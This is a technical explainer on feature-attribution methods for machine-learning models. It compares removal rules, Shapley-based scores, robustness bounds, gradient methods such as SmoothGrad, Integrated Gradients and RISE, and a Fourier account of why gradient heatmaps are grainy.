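Within a column, the scores differ only because each summary includes a different share of the interaction. Between columns, the interaction itself changes, and it becomes negative with conditional averaging. The product term in the model 2x1 + 3x1x2 has a positive coefficient, but in this dataset each feature determines the other, so learning the second one adds nothing. The negative interaction therefore comes from redundancy in the data, not from the model's formula.

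The three rules sometimes agree. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional averaging give the same decomposition when the features are independent. A baseline at the features' averages also gives that decomposition if the model is multilinear as well, meaning that no term contains a power of a feature, as in the running model. In a simulation where the model used only three of four features, they raised the correlation between features from 0 to 0.9. Conditional averaging then gave all four features, including the unused one, equally large pure effects. The full effects were small because the other features made up for whichever one was missing.

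Gevaert and Saeys prove more generally that removal rules correspond to ways of writing a function as a sum of terms, each of which depends only on its own group of features. Every such decomposition comes from some removal rule, and every removal rule produces one. The first direction is simple to prove, because one can define removing a feature as deleting all the terms that involve it. What remains does not depend on that feature, and removing nothing leaves the whole function. Choosing a removal rule is therefore equivalent to choosing how to divide the model into parts. Under mild conditions, the removal rule, the behaviour to explain and the weights of the summary together fully determine an attribution method.

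Some interactions appear in every decomposition. The model 2x1 + 3x1x2 is not a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2, so any removal rule gives it a joint term for at least some inputs. Other interactions come from the removal rule. The model x1 + x2 has no interaction, but conditional averaging gives it an interaction of −σ(x1 + x2) when both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation σ. This happens because each feature partly predicts the other.

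To handle such cases, Gevaert and Saeys state axioms about the model instead of the game. Their "functional null" axiom, for example, requires a score of zero for any feature that has no effect on the model's output. They present these axioms as descriptions of what a method guarantees, not as requirements for every good method.

### Conditional averaging and the laws of probability

Covert and colleagues go further and argue for a particular removal rule. A classifier typically outputs an estimate of the probability of a label Y given the input, and a regression model estimates Y's average. They propose to read the subset function in the same way, with F(x, S) as the estimate for someone who knows only the features in S. These estimates must then be compatible with each other, because the laws of probability connect them. If q is the distribution of the inputs:

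q(y | x_S) = Σ q(y, x_rest | x_S)

= Σ q(y | x_S, x_rest) · q(x_rest | x_S)

= Σ f(x_S, x_rest) · q(x_rest | x_S)

Each sum is over all possible values of the removed features. The first line adds up the probabilities of separate cases, the second applies the definition of conditional probability, and the third inserts the model's output for a complete input. The last line is the conditional average of f. Once f and q are fixed, this is the only subset function that obeys the laws of probability. A similar derivation works for regression.

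Marginal averaging can break these laws, as it does on the two-row dataset. The predictions based on x1 alone, averaged over the values that x1 takes, should equal the prediction based on no features, which is 2.5 under both methods. With conditional averaging, the prediction is 5 when x1 is 1 and 0 when x1 is 0, so the average is 2.5. With marginal averaging, the two predictions are 3.5 and 0, so the average is 1.75.

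The theorem holds for any distribution q. Covert and colleagues call the true data distribution the natural choice, and the result favours ordinary conditional averaging only under that choice. QII, a Shapley-value method from 2016, draws each removed feature separately, which is consistent with a distribution in which all features are independent. Fixed baseline values are consistent with a distribution in which the baseline is the only possible input. The consistency of fixed baselines means little, because the input (1, 1) would then be impossible, and the laws of probability don't constrain expectations conditioned on an impossible event. TreeSHAP's rule is not consistent with any distribution.

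Conditional averaging also gives u a meaning in information theory. Suppose the model is optimal, so that f(x) is the true probability of the label given x. Then F(x, S) is the true probability of the label given the features in S. Suppose also that the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For a single example, u(S) = −ℓ(F(x, S), y) is then log p(y | x_S). Up to a constant, this is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much less surprising the label is to someone who knows the features in S. Averaging over the dataset gives:

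u(S) = I(Y; X_S) + constant

Here I(Y; X_S) is the mutual information, the average amount that the features in S reveal about the label. The constant cancels out of every marginal contribution, so a method such as SAGE divides among the features the information they provide about the label.

For instance, let Y be a fair coin flip and let the features x1 and x2 both be copies of it. Either feature alone reveals one bit of information about Y, and so do both together. The Shapley value credits each feature with half a bit, while removing one feature at a time gives both a score of zero.

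Real models are not optimal, but Covert and colleagues argue that training pushes a model towards the optimum, so its set function approximates the information quantities. The quality of the approximation depends on the model, and a poor approximation can make a feature look uninformative when it is a good predictor. If the loss compares F with the model's own output instead of the true label, the model does not have to be optimal, and u measures information about that output.

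### Should an unused feature get credit?

In the coin-flip example, an optimal model could use x1 and ignore x2, but conditional averaging would still give x2 half the credit. Gevaert and Saeys give a similar example with the model f(x1, x2) = x1 and two normally distributed features that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation σ. At the input (0, 1), the conditional Shapley value of x2 is σ/2, although the model never uses x2. (The paper prints the result as −σ/2, but its own formula gives σ/2.) The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because knowing x2 changes the expected value of x1, and therefore the expected output, so x2 is not a dummy in the game.

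Dominik Janzing and colleagues objected to this in 2019 with a causal argument. A model's inputs cause its output, and setting one input doesn't change the others, however strongly they correlate in the data. So to find the effect of x1, one should set it and let the other inputs vary as they otherwise would, which is marginal averaging. With marginal averaging, a feature that the model ignores always has a Shapley value of zero, because replacing its value never changes the output. On this view, an explanation should be true to the model, even if that means running the model on combinations of values that never occur.

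Covert and colleagues accept that credit for unused features can confuse people, and that a user who wants to know how the model calculates its predictions may prefer a causal removal rule. But they think indirect credit can be useful. If a lender's model ignores gender but relies on an occupation code closely correlated with it, conditional averaging can reveal the connection. They also find some support in psychology. When people imagine how an accident could have turned out differently, they tend to replace its surprising parts with likelier events. Conditional averaging similarly weights replacement values by how plausible they are given the rest of the input.

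Hugh Chen and colleagues took up the question in 2020, and Gevaert and Saeys call the discussion the "indirect influence debate". They conclude that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. The probability argument is mathematically sound, but it can't settle the question because it assumes that F should estimate the label well from partial information. Someone who wants F to show what the function f does with its inputs has no reason to accept that assumption.

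### How far the scores can move

A user may also want to know whether a slightly different input, or a slightly different model, would have produced very different scores. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Chris Lin, Ian Covert and Su-In Lee prove a limit for each case. They assume that the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs, and that it always lies between −B and B. If φ(f, x) is the list of scores for model f at input x, then:

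‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ g · h · ‖x − x′‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The factor g depends on the removal rule and h on the summary:

| Choice | Factor |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline or marginal averaging | g = L |
| Conditional averaging | g = L + 2BM |
| Shapley value, Banzhaf value or removing one feature | h = 2√d |
| Mean when included | h = √d |

h is derived as follows. With a fixed baseline, moving the input changes each value of u by at most L times the distance moved. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such values, so it changes by at most 2L times that distance, as does any average of marginal contributions. Combining the d scores into one distance multiplies the bound by √d. RISE's summary averages values instead of differences, so its bound has no factor of 2.

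Conditional averaging has an extra term because changing a kept feature also changes the likely values of the removed ones. M is an upper bound on how fast those values change. If the features are independent, M is 0 and the extra term disappears. For two normally distributed features with variance 1, the paper's formula gives an M of about 0.6 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 5 at 0.99. For some datasets no finite M exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee for conditional averaging.

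These limits cover the worst case, and the actual change can be much smaller. If the inputs in the running example lie between 0 and 1, L is √34, or about 5.8. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1) changes the Shapley values with zeros from (3.5, 1.5) to (3.15, 1.35). That is a distance of about 0.38, and the theorem's limit is 1.65. For an image with 50,176 pixels, h is 448, so the guarantee is weak unless L is very small. Lin, Covert and Lee still found a practical use for the theorem. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps a network's weights small, tends to lower L, and in their tests on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, networks trained with more of it had more stable Shapley values.

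The second theorem compares two models at the same input:

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f′, x)‖ ≤ h · ‖f − f′‖

Here ‖f − f′‖ is the largest difference between the two models' outputs. With a fixed baseline or marginal averaging, this maximum is taken over all possible inputs. With conditional averaging, it is taken only over inputs that can actually occur. Conditional averaging therefore has a stronger guarantee against changes to the model, although its guarantee against changes to the input is weaker.

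Researchers have deliberately built models that hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP. Such a model can behave differently on the artificial inputs these methods create, without changing its predictions for real cases. Other researchers showed that conditional averaging can expose the hidden features.

But the same property means conditional averaging can miss real differences between models. The model 5x2 agrees with the running model on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs in the two-row dataset. Conditional averaging therefore gives both models Shapley values of (1.25, 1.25), although 5x2 ignores x1. Replacing removed features with zeros instead gives scores of (0, 5) for 5x2 and (3.5, 1.5) for the running model. Whether giving both models the same scores is a strength or a failure depends on what the explanation should be true to.

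The two theorems don't distinguish between the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and removing one feature, because all three have the same h. Adding up the errors in u over all the subsets, instead of taking the largest, does distinguish between them. With ten features, an error of total size 1 can move the scores by up to 0.06 for the Banzhaf value, 0.45 for the Shapley value and 3.3 for removing one feature. The Banzhaf value is the most robust of the summaries that average marginal contributions and treat features symmetrically. The Shapley value is the only one of these summaries that also satisfies efficiency.

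### Which choices matter in practice

Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations of choices, 68 of them new, on three datasets. They combined each of the five summaries in the table of axioms with five removal rules: default values, uniformly random values, separate draws for each feature, marginal averaging, and a surrogate model that approximates conditional averaging. On one dataset, they could also train a separate model for every subset of features.

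That dataset was census data, and the model used 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 256 people, the researchers measured the average distance between explanations that differed in only one choice. Among the summaries, RISE's mean when included gave very different results from the others, as expected, since it is the only one that does not average marginal contributions. The Shapley value gave results fairly close to those of the other three. Among the removal rules, default values and uniformly random values gave very different results from the rest. Marginal averaging and separate draws for each feature gave nearly identical results, which suggests that correlations between the features had little effect on this model.

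The researchers then treated the separately trained models as the best available approximation of true conditional averaging. The surrogate came closest to them on average but occasionally made large errors.

Scores on an unusual scale can still rank features well. On genetic data from 510 breast cancer patients, Covert and colleagues explained a model's overall loss, ranked 100 genes, and trained new models on the top 1 to 20. The surrogate with the Shapley value did best overall, and the mean when included did about as well. Scoring genes by adding them one at a time did poorly, possibly because it ignores interactions.

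The choices made more difference on handwritten digits, where neighbouring pixels are strongly related. With the surrogate, removing one pixel at a time had almost no effect on the loss and produced mostly noise, because the missing pixel was predictable from the others. With zeros as the default, pixels that were already zero could receive no credit, even though the empty space at the top of a 4 is what distinguishes it from a 9.

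To score these explanations, the researchers deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how far the model's loss rose. Such a test needs a removal rule of its own, so they ran it with three. The table gives the average loss over 100 digits for explanations that use the Shapley value, where a higher figure is better:

| Removal rule in the explanation | Test deletes with zeros | Test deletes with the surrogate | Test uses a new model trained with missing pixels |
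|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Marginal averaging | 6.80 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

The tests that delete with zeros and with the surrogate each favour explanations that remove features the same way. The new model, meant to be more neutral, approximates conditional averaging as the surrogate does, so the surrogate's better results with it aren't independent evidence. The Shapley value had the best deletion score among the five summaries in all three tests. Covert and colleagues attribute this, too, partly to the design of the tests, which remove pixels one after another and so pass through subsets of every size, as the Shapley formula does.

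## How does the probabilistic view describe an explanation method?

The probabilistic view starts from small or large random changes to the input instead of from missing features. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe each method by three components:

- The perturbation distribution, p(x̃ | x, σ), from which the method draws altered copies x̃ of the input x. The perturbation scale σ controls how far the copies spread.
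- The explainer, which is the quantity the method computes on each copy. It is usually the gradient ∇f(x̃) or a finite difference.
- The summary statistic, which is the mean of the explainer's values or the mean of their squares.

With the gradient and the mean, the score of feature i is:

a_i = E[∂f(x̃)/∂x_i]

The finite difference for feature i is:

Δ_i = (f(x̃) − f(x)) / (x̃_i − x_i)

### Gradients at the input and around it

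The plain gradient is the simplest case. Its distribution puts all the probability on x, so every copy is the input itself and averaging changes nothing. The running model, f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2, has the gradient (2 + 3x2, 3x1), which is (5, 3) at the input (1, 1).

Input×Gradient uses the same distribution but multiplies the gradient by the feature values. This changes nothing at (1, 1), but at (2, 1) it turns the gradient (5, 6) into (10, 6). *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) discusses whether to multiply. In a linear model, the product is the feature's contribution to the output, which is a good reason to multiply. But a pixel with value 0 then always scores 0, so if black is coded as 0, the heatmap can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

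A gradient at a single point can also miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature model whose output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, and x is the only possible cause. But the model is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0.

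SmoothGrad spreads the copies out by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature:

a_i = E[∂f(x + ε)/∂x_i], where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

For the running model this gives (2 + 3E[x̃2], 3E[x̃1]). The noise averages to zero, so both expectations are 1. Because each slope is linear in the features, the scores are (5, 3) for any σ, the same as without noise. In the one-feature model, noise changes the score. With σ = 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives 0.16. With σ = 0.5, it gives 0.02.

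SmoothGrad's scores are the exact gradient of a smoothed model that returns the mean of f over the noisy copies, because averaging the gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of the average. In their later paper on grainy heatmaps, Mehrpanah and colleagues accordingly treat a perturbation distribution as one way to replace the network with a smoother surrogate. The explanation then describes the surrogate, and how well it describes the original network is a separate question.

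Smilkov and colleagues added the noise because the gradient for a single pixel fluctuated widely even when they changed a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. They suggested that these fluctuations mean little and that a local average is more informative. Heatmaps looked best with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and using more than 50 copies brought little visible improvement. They judged this by eye because they had no correct heatmap to compare against, and the best noise level varied from image to image.

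### Integrated Gradients as an average along a line

Integrated Gradients draws its copies from the straight line between the baseline s and the input x, with every point on the line equally likely. It multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline:

x̃ = s + α(x − s), where α is uniform between 0 and 1

a_i = (x_i − s_i) · E[∂f(x̃)/∂x_i]

For the running model at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the copies are the points (α, α) and the gradient at each is (2 + 3α, 3α). The average of α is 1/2, so the scores are (3.5, 1.5). They add up to 5, as completeness requires. In the one-feature model, the slope is 1 on half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole rise in output.

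The scores (3.5, 1.5) are also the Shapley values of the running model when removed features are set to zero, but Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs. At (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley value splits it equally.

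All the features must share the same α. Mehrpanah and colleagues omit this requirement because they write the distribution for one pixel at a time to keep the notation simple. Suppose the model is x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. With a shared α, each slope is α², which averages 1/3, and the three scores add up to 1. If each feature had an independent α, each slope would average 1/4 and the total would be 3/4, so completeness would fail.

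Mehrpanah and colleagues use the perturbation scale σ to set how much of the line from the input to the baseline the copies cover. The copies cover the whole line when σ = 1 and stop halfway to the baseline when σ = 0.5, where the average gradient of the running model is (4.25, 2.25). As σ shrinks to 0, the average gradient approaches the plain gradient, (5, 3).

The table compares the four methods at two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0):

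| Method | Where the copies lie | Explainer | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | At the input | Gradient | (5, 3) | (5, 6) |
| Input×Gradient | At the input | Gradient times input | (5, 3) | (10, 6) |
| SmoothGrad | In a cloud around the input | Gradient | (5, 3) | (5, 6) |
| Integrated Gradients | Along the line to the baseline | Gradient times distance from baseline | (3.5, 1.5) | (7, 3) |

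Describing a path as a distribution is a choice, and Sarpong and Commey keep the two apart. They class Integrated Gradients by its path and reserve "perturbation distribution" for methods such as LIME, occlusion and RISE. Merging the two has the advantage of showing that some variants differ only in where the copies lie. For instance, Smilkov and colleagues combined SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, which amounts to adding noise to points on the line. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws the baseline at random from the line, and proves that this is equivalent to keeping the baseline fixed and weighting the points on the line unequally. Points near the input get more weight because more of the shortened paths pass through them.

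### The mean or the mean square

Positive and negative slopes can cancel in a mean. For the model x², the slope is negative to the left of x = 0 and positive to the right, so SmoothGrad gives 0 at that point at every noise level. The mean of the squared slopes there is 4σ², which at least shows that the output depends on x. Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squares partly because they can't cancel.

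Squaring also hides whether a feature raised or lowered the output, and the squared values no longer add up to the change in output. For the running model, squaring the gradients along the line gives (13, 3) instead of (3.5, 1.5).

Squared scores also depend on σ in cases where the plain means do not. For the running model, SmoothGrad with squares gives (25 + 9σ², 9 + 9σ²), because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance. With little noise, the score for x1 is almost three times the score for x2. With σ = 1, the scores are (34, 18), so the score for x1 is less than twice the score for x2.

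Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the data. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures by taking absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In such photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one can produce opposite signs. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class.

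### Masked copies of the input

RISE and occlusion are harder to fit into this scheme because neither computes a gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues include them by treating the masked images as the altered copies and a finite difference as the explainer.

Let r_i be 1 if a copy replaces feature i with its baseline value, and 0 if it keeps the original value:

x̃_i = (1 − r_i)x_i + r_i s_i

If we ignore the step that enlarges and shifts the masks, each r_i in RISE is a separate coin flip. In occlusion, exactly one r_i is 1 in each copy. If the features are patches, all the pixels in a patch share one r_i. Mehrpanah and colleagues give both methods the same formula, a set of spikes at the original and baseline values. This formula lists the values a pixel can take but not which combinations occur, and the two methods differ in those combinations. For the running model, RISE uses all four combinations,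 and occlusion uses only the two that replace a single feature.

In this notation, RISE's score is E[f(x̃) | r_i = 0], which gave (3.5, 2.5) for the running model.

### From masked predictions to a finite difference

Mehrpanah and colleagues start from the average of the mask times the output, E[r_i f(x̃)]. First they subtract and add the original output:

E[r_i f(x̃)] = E[r_i (f(x̃) − f(x))] + E[r_i] · f(x)

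Then they multiply and divide by the change in the feature:

E[r_i f(x̃)] = E[r_i (x̃_i − x_i) · Δ_i] + E[r_i] · f(x)

The first term is a weighted finite difference. The second contains only the original output and the probability that a copy replaces feature i. The paper drops the second term because rescaling a heatmap for display removes it, and concludes that such methods "are also estimating the gradient".

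The running model has only four masks, so it is easy to check:

| Replaced features | Output | Δ1 | Δ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Undefined | Undefined |
| x1 | 0 | 5 | Undefined |
| x2 | 2 | Undefined | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the four masks are equally likely, E[r_i f(x̃)] is 0 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. Subtracting the dropped term, which is 2.5 for both features, gives −2.5 for x1 and −2 for x2. The weighted finite differences give the same values, −(5 + 5)/4 for x1 and −(3 + 5)/4 for x2.

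These averages cover the copies in which the feature is replaced, so the more important feature has the lower value. Ranking the features as RISE does therefore requires reversing the order. Mehrpanah and colleagues negate the scores of both methods in their experiments, although they justify this by a minus sign in their Fourier formula.

The rewriting works only if a mask value of 1 means that a feature is replaced, but their notation is inconsistent on this point. In RISE's own masks, 1 means that a pixel stays. With that convention, the weight would be non-zero only for unchanged features, where the finite difference is undefined. The explainer they list for both methods, α(α − 1)Δ with α as the mask, also fails because it is zero whether α is 0 or 1.

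### When the dropped term matters

Dropping E[r_i] · f(x) leaves the ranking unchanged if every feature has the same chance of replacement. Otherwise it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the masks independently replace x1 with probability 0.2 and x2 with probability 0.8. The averages E[r_i f(x̃)] are then 0 and 1.28, so x1, with the lower average, ranks first. Subtracting the dropped terms, 1 and 4, gives −1 and −2.72, which puts x2 first.

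RISE avoids this because its grid cells all have the same probability of being kept, and Petsiuk and colleagues also divide each pixel's total by that probability. After the division, the leftover term is f(x) for every pixel, even if the probabilities differ.

Occlusion with overlapping patches needs the same correction. In their comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues moved a 64-by-64-pixel patch across a 224-by-224-pixel image, eight pixels at a time. Of the patch's 441 positions, 64 cover a given pixel near the centre and only one covers a corner pixel. Without division by the number of patches that cover each pixel, the dropped terms for these two pixels would differ by a factor of 64.

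### When the quotient is undefined

If a copy keeps feature i, then x̃_i − x_i is 0 and Δ_i is undefined. The weight r_i is also 0, so we can leave those copies out, as in the calculation above.

This fix fails when a feature already equals its baseline value. In the running model at (1, 0), the output is 2. Replacing x2 with 0 changes nothing, so Δ2 is undefined for every mask. But half of the masks that "replace" x2 also replace x1, which drops the output to 0. The average E[r_2 (f(x̃) − f(x))] is therefore −0.5, and no finite difference in x2 can account for it. Similarly, when an image is masked with black, RISE gives a pixel that was already black a score that comes entirely from changes to other pixels.

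### Do these methods estimate the gradient?

Occlusion comes closest to measuring the gradient when it replaces one feature at a time, because each quotient is then an average slope between the baseline and the input. For the running model, the quotients match the gradient. But in the one-feature model that flattens at 1, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 1/2, while the gradient at 2 is 0. So even when occlusion replaces a single feature, the quotient can differ from the gradient at the input if the step is large.

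When a patch covers many pixels, they all change together, so we can't tell from the drop in output which of them caused it. Ancona and colleagues varied the size of a grey patch on a photograph and found that the heatmap focused on the main subject only when the patch was large.

RISE changes about half the image in every copy. In the running model, the mean quotient over the masks that replace a feature is 5 for x1 and 4 for x2, while the gradient is (5, 3). The score for x2 is too high because, when a mask replaces both features, the quotient divides the entire drop of 5 by the change in x2 alone.

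Smaller steps don't remove this error. If each replacement moves a feature only a tiny fraction of the way to the baseline, the mean quotients approach 6.5 and 5.5, because each feature gets its own slope plus half of the other's. Using more masks doesn't help either, because the error is in the average itself and isn't sampling noise.

Yet changing many features at once does not rule out estimating a gradient. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, show how to do it from the model's outputs alone. Their method needs a smooth distribution centred on the input, and it weights each output by how the log-probability of the copy changes as the centre moves. With Gaussian noise, the estimate is:

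a_i = E[f(x + ε) · ε_i] / σ²

For the running model, the output at a noisy copy is 5 + 5ε1 + 3ε2 + 3ε1ε2. Multiplying by ε1 and averaging leaves only 5σ², and multiplying by ε2 leaves only 3σ², so the estimate is exactly (5, 3). The noise in x2 raises the output as often as it lowers it, whatever the value of x1, so its effect cancels out of x1's score. Masks only move features towards the baseline, so the effects of the other features build up instead of cancelling.

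Cai and Wunder's experiments show how much the difference can matter. On ImageNet, they replaced pixels with blurred ones in order of their attribution scores and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell, where a higher figure means a faster fall. SmoothGrad scored 0.378 and their direct estimate of the gradient scored 0.381, both slightly below the 0.400 for replacing pixels in random order. RISE scored 0.766. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, because when they used Gaussian noise instead of blurring, SmoothGrad scored 0.856, the direct estimate 0.729 and RISE 0.870. Still, the wide gap in the first test shows that RISE ranks pixels differently from the gradient.

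The claim holds in a weaker sense. If the model is close to linear over the range of the masks, and every feature has the same independent chance of replacement, the surplus from the other features does not affect the order. RISE then ranks features by the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline. Subtracting the mean output over the copies that replace a feature from the mean over those that keep it cancels the other features' effects, which recovers the values as well as the order. With tiny steps, dividing this difference by the step size gives (5, 3) for the running model. With full replacement it gives (3.5, 1.5), the same scores as LIME with equal weights.

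## What does Fourier analysis reveal about gradient explanations, and where does it break down?

Explanations that average gradients over altered copies of the input depend on how far the copies spread from the original. Fourier analysis, which represents a function as a sum of waves, describes that dependence exactly. Mehrpanah and colleagues built their probabilistic framework for this purpose. Their result for averaged gradients is correct and explains several puzzles about heatmaps, but their formula for averaged squared gradients is wrong.

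Take one pixel, hold the rest of the image fixed, and plot the model's output as the pixel's brightness x goes from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Under mild conditions, we can write the resulting curve as:

f(x) = ∫ f̂(ω) exp(2πiωx) dω

The frequency ω counts cycles per unit of brightness, and exp(2πiωx) is compact notation for a cosine and a sine wave of that frequency. The Fourier transform of f, written f̂(ω), gives the height of each wave and the position of its crests. Slow waves make up the curve's overall trend, and fast waves make up its kinks and wiggles.

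These waves run over a pixel's value, whereas image processing normally uses waves that run over its position in the image. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025), for example, splits a photograph into a low band that carries a dog's silhouette and a high band that carries edges and fine detail. A picket fence has a high frequency in that sense regardless of the model. Frequency over pixel values is a property of the model, and it is high if the output rises and falls many times as one pixel brightens.

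### What the gradient and the noise do to a wave

A single wave, f(x) = sin(2πνx), completes ν cycles between black and white. Its slope is 2πν cos(2πνx), so taking the gradient multiplies the wave's height by 2πν and shifts it by a quarter of a cycle. A wave with 20 cycles is therefore amplified 20 times as much as a wave with one.

Now add random noise ε to the pixel and average the slope. If the noise is symmetric around zero:

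E[2πν cos(2πν(x + ε))] = 2πν cos(2πνx) · E[cos(2πνε)]

The last factor measures how much of the wave remains. When the noise is small compared with one cycle, all the copies fall on nearly the same part of the wave, and the factor is close to 1. When the noise covers several cycles, upward and downward slopes cancel, and the factor is close to 0.

The same happens to every wave in the sum, which gives the main result:

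E[f′(x + ε)] = ∫ 2πiω · p̂(ω) · f̂(ω) exp(2πiωx) dω

Here p̂(ω) = E[exp(2πiωε)] is the Fourier transform of the noise distribution. The gradient contributes the factor 2πω (the i is the quarter-cycle shift), and the noise contributes p̂(ω), which is never larger than 1. An operation that multiplies each frequency by its own factor is a filter. Mehrpanah and colleagues state that the gradient is a high-pass filter, which favours fast waves (Theorem 2), and that any perturbation distribution is a low-pass filter, which weakens them (Theorem 1). The combination is usually a band-pass filter.

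For SmoothGrad's Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the combined factor, or gain, is:

2πω · exp(−2π²σ²ω²)

Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 − 4π²σ²ω² = 0, so the gain is largest at ω = 1/(2πσ). With σ = 0.1 the favoured frequency is about 1.6 cycles, and with σ = 0.01 it is about 16. The table gives the gain for three waves:

| Frequency | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
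| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 126 | 57 | Almost 0 |

At the noise level Smilkov and colleagues prefer, 10% to 20% of the pixel range, SmoothGrad therefore gives the most weight to waves that complete about 0.8 to 1.6 cycles between black and white. Its output mostly reflects trends that rise and fall about once over that range.

Averaging a function over Gaussian noise is the same as convolving it with a Gaussian, which blurs it. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, uses this identity to suppress high-frequency artefacts, although it averages a quantity derived from the gradient rather than the raw gradient.

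Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expanded the average as a series, which for one feature begins:

f′ + (σ²/2) f‴ + (σ⁴/8) f⁗′ + …

Here f⁗′ is the fifth derivative. They found no smoothing term in the series, only the gradient and higher derivatives. But for a sine wave, each further pair of derivatives multiplies f′ by −4π²ν², so the series becomes:

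f′ · (1 − 2π²ν²σ² + (2π²ν²σ²)²/2 − …)

Smoothing with noise multiplies the wave by exp(−2π²ν²σ²), and the bracket is the series expansion of that factor. Each higher derivative contributes one term.

### Why plain gradients are noisy and results change with σ

To see the effect on an explanation, add a small, fast ripple to the running model:

f(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x1x2 + 0.1 sin(40πx2)

The ripple has 20 cycles per unit and never moves the output by more than 0.1. At (1, 1) it is zero, so the output is still 5. But its slope there is 0.1 × 40π, or about 12.6, which swamps the original slope of 3. The SmoothGrad scores are:

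| Noise | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15.6 |
| σ = 0.01 | 5 | 8.7 |
| σ = 0.1 | 5 | 3.0 |

The plain gradient ranks x2 first because of a term that hardly affects the output. Once σ passes about 0.015, x1 ranks first. The ranking changes because a larger σ filters out more of the high frequencies, while the model and the input stay the same. Two people who run SmoothGrad with different noise levels can therefore get conflicting heatmaps without either making a mistake.

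Some ripples have no effect on real images. An ordinary photograph stores brightness in 256 levels. A ripple with exactly one cycle per level would have the same value at every level, yet the gradient would multiply its height by about 1,600.

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise in gradient heatmaps reflects how a network classifies or has a more superficial cause. The Fourier account suggests that both are partly true, because the ripples are part of the model but the gradient amplifies them in proportion to their frequency.

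The exact average removes a fast ripple almost completely, but averaging a finite number of copies leaves some of it. With σ = 0.1, the slope for x2 varies between copies with a standard deviation of about 8.9. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, and averaging that many leaves a typical error of 8.9/√50, or about 1.3, in x2's score of 3. The error for x1 is about 0.04. Some grain can therefore remain as sampling error even when the noise level is high enough to remove it from the exact average.

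A heatmap is grainy only when neighbouring pixels get very different scores, so a large slope at one pixel isn't enough. Suppose two neighbours with brightness 1 and 0.975 feed into identical copies of the ripple. The ripple's slope is +12.6 at the first and −12.6 at the second, because their brightness differs by half a cycle. The two pixels therefore get opposite scores even though they look almost the same.

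In their later paper on grainy heatmaps, Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a theorem based on a similar idea. They show that when neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, as in photographs, the more very high-frequency content a model has, the more very fine spatial detail appears in its gradient. They prove this only for the highest frequencies, and caution that the relationship may fail at low ones. The proof also replaces the network with a simpler function of the kind used in kernel methods, and considers a single training example.

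The Fourier account doesn't identify where the ripples come from. The later paper points to ReLU, the most common nonlinear function in image networks, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its sharp corner at zero adds high frequencies. FORGrad is a method that filters the gradient itself. According to *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, the work on FORGrad traces the noise mainly to max-pooling and striding, two operations that shrink an image as it passes through a network. The two explanations are compatible, since a network can use ReLU as well as these operations.

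### What the derivation assumes

In an appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the perturbation distribution as a signal fed to the network and assume that the network responds to it linearly. They call this a strong assumption and say its validity depends on how closely the perturbed copies cluster around the input.

The main result doesn't need that assumption. The average of f′ over a distribution is always linear in the distribution, however nonlinear f is, because mixing two distributions mixes their averages in the same proportions. The derivation needs f to have a Fourier transform, though, and strictly speaking many networks have none, because their output can grow without limit as a pixel's value grows. Flattening f outside the range that the copies realistically reach avoids this problem and barely changes the average.

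Working with one pixel at a time also hides something. SmoothGrad adds noise to every pixel at once, and a wave can run across many of them. For a wave with frequency ω_i in pixel i, the gain for that pixel is:

2πω_i · exp(−2π²σ²(ω_1² + ω_2² + … + ω_d²))

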